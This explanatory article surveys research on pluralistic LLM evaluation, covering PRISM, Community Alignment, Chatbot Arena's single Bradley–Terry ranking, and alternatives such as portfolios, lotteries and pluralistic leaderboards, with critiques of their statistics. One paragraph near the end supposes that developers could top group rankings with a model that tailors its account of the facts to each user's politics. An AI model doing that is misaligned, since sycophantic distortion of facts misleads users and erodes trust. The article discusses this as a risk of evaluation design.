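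Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew a sample of Americans, found its favourite model, and checked how other Americans had rated that model. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that others disliked, and all-male samples tended to make worse choices for women and non-binary people. Samples of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than mixed samples of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white.

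No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one in the American sample was a participant's top choice 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that all spoke English. Other researchers can measure this bias in PRISM's data and correct for some of it, but they can't do so with Arena's data.

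### Community Alignment

Recruiting varied raters isn't enough if the answers they see are all alike. For example, some people who tell a chatbot about a bereavement would want religious comfort and others would not, but raters can't express that difference if both answers are secular. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, use a similar example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) to argue that existing preference data miss much of what people want.

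A survey of 15,000 people used nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. On most prompts, the answers ranged from traditional to secular values, or from security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, and these values explained little of the difference between countries. A separate ranking for each country would therefore miss most of this disagreement.

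The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The exact percentage is uncertain because a model judge placed the answers on the scales, with 80% to 91% accuracy on answers of known type, and because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama.

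To get more varied answers, the team asked one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". In a test with everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a much larger dataset than PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | 5 |
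| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | 2,582 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

The Community Alignment prompts with ten or more raters show directly how much people disagree about the same answers, which Arena's single votes can't. But the dataset is mainly a training resource and doesn't rank models, so it doesn't show which model each group would prefer.

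### How one score hides a split

Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A to B and B to C, while the other 40% rank the three in the opposite order. Everyone votes consistently, and each pair gets 100 votes. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 to 40.

The Bradley–Terry formula puts A about 47 points above B, and B about 47 points above C. It would give the same scores if all voters found the models almost equal, but here A, the top-ranked model, is the last choice of 40% of voters.

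*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations that would produce the same results in every pairwise comparison of six models. In one, everyone's favourite is among the top three models. In the other, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least. A site could tell the populations apart only by collecting several comparisons from the same person, but Chatbot Arena's early visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average.

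### Grouping Arena's votes by language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that Arena's votes contain many hidden splits. They analysed about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, on 52 models in 116 languages. About 72% of these votes cancelled out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This shows that the overall ranking predicts little about a single vote, and it gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of cases. The cancellation alone doesn't prove there are opposing groups, since any pair that divides voters 64 to 36 would produce the same percentage.

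The researchers then fitted a separate ranking for each language, language family and type of task with at least 50 votes. Rankings for a single language or family fitted that group's votes far better than the overall ranking did, and the gap between the best and worst models was up to a hundred times larger. Grouping by task alone hardly helped. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

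These figures probably exaggerate the effect of language, because the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 50 votes among 52 models, each model appears fewer than two times on average. If the votes in a group never contradict each other, widening the gaps between models always improves the fit, so the formula has no finite solution. Small groups can therefore produce enormous gaps and a nearly perfect fit even if people vote at random. The task groups were mostly much larger, which may be why they showed no such improvement. Random groups of votes had smaller gaps than language groups, but this is evidence of a real language effect only if the random groups were equally small.

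Moondra and colleagues also understate the differences between leading models. They calculate that a 50-point lead on Arena gives a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's own scale the figure is 57%.

Rankings can differ between languages even when voters share the same values. Polish voters, for example, may mark a model down because it writes clumsy Polish. A Polish ranking would still help someone choosing a model for Polish customers, but it wouldn't show that Poles want a different kind of assistant.

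### What each remedy would recommend

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single ranking. The table applies them to the example with a 60/40 split.

| Method | Result in the example | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry ranking | A, B, C | Votes |
| Separate rankings | A, B, C for one group and C, B, A for the other | Each voter's group |
| Portfolio of two models | A and C | An estimate of each voter's wider preferences |
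| Maximal lottery | A every time | Votes |
| Robust lottery | A half the time, C half the time | Each voter's group |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | A, B, C is acceptable | Several votes from each person |
| User-weighted ranking | Depends on the user's weights | The subject of each prompt |

Separate rankings give everyone in the example the right advice, but only if the site knows which group each person belongs to. The survey for Community Alignment suggests that country would be a poor guide. Small groups also leave gaps in the evidence. Among votes on creative writing in Italian, Moondra and colleagues found that one version of Llama 4 had beaten GPT-4.1 Mini and that OpenAI's o3 had beaten an Amazon model. The formula ranked all four models, even though none of these votes compared either of the first two with either of the last two.

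### Portfolios

A portfolio is a small set of rankings or models chosen so that nearly everyone has at least one that suits them. Moondra and colleagues count a vote as "covered" if a ranking gave the winner at least some minimum probability, such as 65%. One of their methods picks the ranking that covers the most votes, sets those votes aside, and repeats this with the remaining votes until it has covered a target share, such as 95%. In the 60/40 example, two rankings cover every vote.

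On Arena's data, five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Five confident rankings made at random would cover about as many votes as these five. Each would place the winner higher in half the votes, so the chance that at least one of them does so for a given vote is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. With a 65% threshold, the five chosen rankings came from votes on Thai prompts and on particular kinds of Dutch, Japanese, Arabic and Romanian prompts. Most voters wrote in other languages, so these rankings seem unlikely to represent five real groups of voters.

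The paper also selects portfolios of models, and reports that one set of six covered 39% of votes, against 21% for the top six in the overall ranking. These percentages don't seem comparable, because DeepSeek R1 alone covers 29.5% of votes in another of the paper's portfolios, yet the overall top six includes DeepSeek R1 and reportedly covers only 21%.

A list of good but different models is still a sensible idea. Three of the top five models in the overall ranking were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a user who disliked one would probably dislike the others. A more varied list would give that user a better chance of finding a suitable model.

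### Maximal lotteries

A lottery assigns each model a probability, as if a service answered each request with a model drawn at random. A *maximal* lottery is one that no single model, or mixture of models, beats on average. For every possible opponent *j*, it has to satisfy

sum over all models *i* of p(i) × M(i, j) ≥ 0

where p(i) is the probability of drawing model *i*, and M(i, j) is the share of votes for *i* over *j* minus the share for *j* over *i*. At least one such lottery always exists, even when preferences run in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each model gets a probability of one third.

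The method also resists crowding by near-copies. If a developer enters ten identical versions of a model, together they get the probability that one would have received. But a maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, A beats each of the others by 20 percentage points, so the lottery always picks A.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a *robust* lottery, chosen by calculating the margins separately for each group and finding the best result for the worst-served group. In the example, this lottery picks A and C half the time each. Against either group's favourite, it wins 25% of that group's votes, counting a draw against the same model as half a win. Choosing A every time would win none of the second group's votes against C. The robust lottery never picks B, even though B is nobody's last choice, because B would lose all of each group's votes against that group's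 favourite.

The researchers can also set how large a shift in the mix of voters the lottery must withstand. If that shift is less than ten percentage points between the two groups, A keeps its majority and remains the only choice.

With Arena's votes grouped by four languages, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues tested their lotteries on the 20% of votes they had held back. Greater caution raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The pattern was similar for ethnic groups in HUMAINE's data. Because these results come from votes not used to build the lotteries, they are better evidence of real differences between groups than Moondra and colleagues' fit.

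The examples of the sharpest disagreements are weaker evidence. In one, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini. But the comparison used only 5 Chinese, 10 Russian and 17 Polish votes. If voters had no real preference between two models, the three smaller groups would all disagree with the English one about an eighth of the time. With 253 pairs of models to search, a few such reversals would probably appear by chance.

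A lottery is also an odd way to recommend a model to one person. In the example, it gives everybody their least favourite model half the time, whereas a portfolio lets people try both and keep the one they like.

### Pluralistic leaderboards

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but change the order so that large groups find a model they like near the top. A ranking fails their test, called local stability, if for some value of *k*, more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top *k*.

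The ordinary ranking passes with three models, because only 40% of users prefer C to both of the top two, A and B, and the limit for a top two is 50%. It fails with six models and the same 60/40 split. The top three are then the minority's three least favourite models, so 40% of users prefer the last-place model to all three, which is above the 33% limit for a top three. Moving the last-place model into the top three would solve the problem.

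To find a better ranking from votes, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Ask a sample of users to compare several models each.
2. Choose a model, or a small set of models, that serves many of these users well.
3. Set aside the users who are now well served.
4. Choose the next model or set for the users who remain, and repeat.

The researchers tested both new methods in a simulation with 20 leading models from Arena's data. The simulated users' tastes clustered around the rankings for Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. When users followed their category's ranking closely, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models, while both new methods passed at every list length. When tastes varied a great deal within each category, the Bradley–Terry ranking passed too, because no large group of users wanted the same missing model.

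This shows that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but not that it affects Arena's real voters, who may each ask about different subjects, such as code and poetry. The formal guarantee is also loose. It allows up to about 64/k of users to prefer the same missing model, so it sets no limit for the first 64 places. Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run their methods on Arena's existing votes, because the methods must choose each comparison based on the same user's earlier answers.

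### Rankings that users weight themselves

Jung and colleagues let the person who needs a model choose the weights. They sorted Arena's prompts into 400 narrow subjects within 53 broader ones, and built a tool in which users select subjects, give some extra weight and see a new ranking. If the 60% in the example were judging code and the 40% were judging fiction, a programmer could put A first and a novelist could put C first. Subject weights wouldn't separate the two groups if they asked about the same subjects but differed in taste.

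The choice of topics can change the ranking considerably. The ranking for data processing correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking, compared with over 0.93 for home maintenance. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 was 19th overall but first in maths, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. They often found that a broad subject included material they didn't need. One participant, who was choosing a model for maths teaching, removed the advanced topics. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on too few votes. These decisions were sensible, but the study didn't test whether participants chose better models as a result. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that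 reflect a narrow aim or their organisation's biases.

### The case for a single ranking

A company that can afford only one model still has to choose one, and knowing that its customers disagree doesn't settle which. A single ranking at least applies a known rule, and it is more precise than separate rankings for each group. Dividing the same votes equally among ten groups makes each group's margins of error about three times as wide, and reporting more groups makes it more likely that one of them will show a surprising result by chance.

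Group rankings could also reward models for telling people what they want to hear. If a site published a separate ranking for each party's supporters, a developer could climb all of them with a model that adapted its account of the facts to the user's politics. Voters might not object to such a model. Jung and colleagues examined 81 Arena comparisons on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The one-sided answer won 54% of the time, which is too close to even to show a preference either way. Kirk and colleagues also question whether every preference is legitimate, since people may want things that harm themselves or others.

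Some questions shouldn't depend on anyone's vote. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to maths questions with a definite solution. When only one of the two answers being compared was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. Weighting groups of voters differently could change that percentage but not which answer was correct. A rule that protects large minorities also has a drawback for safety, because it would protect a large group of users who wanted help with fraud.

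In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with fairly little disagreement. Their ratings for whether a model should match their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. This suggests that a benchmark could hold every model to the same standard of accuracy and safety and report group differences in style and values separately, though someone would still have to decide which disputed claims count as facts.
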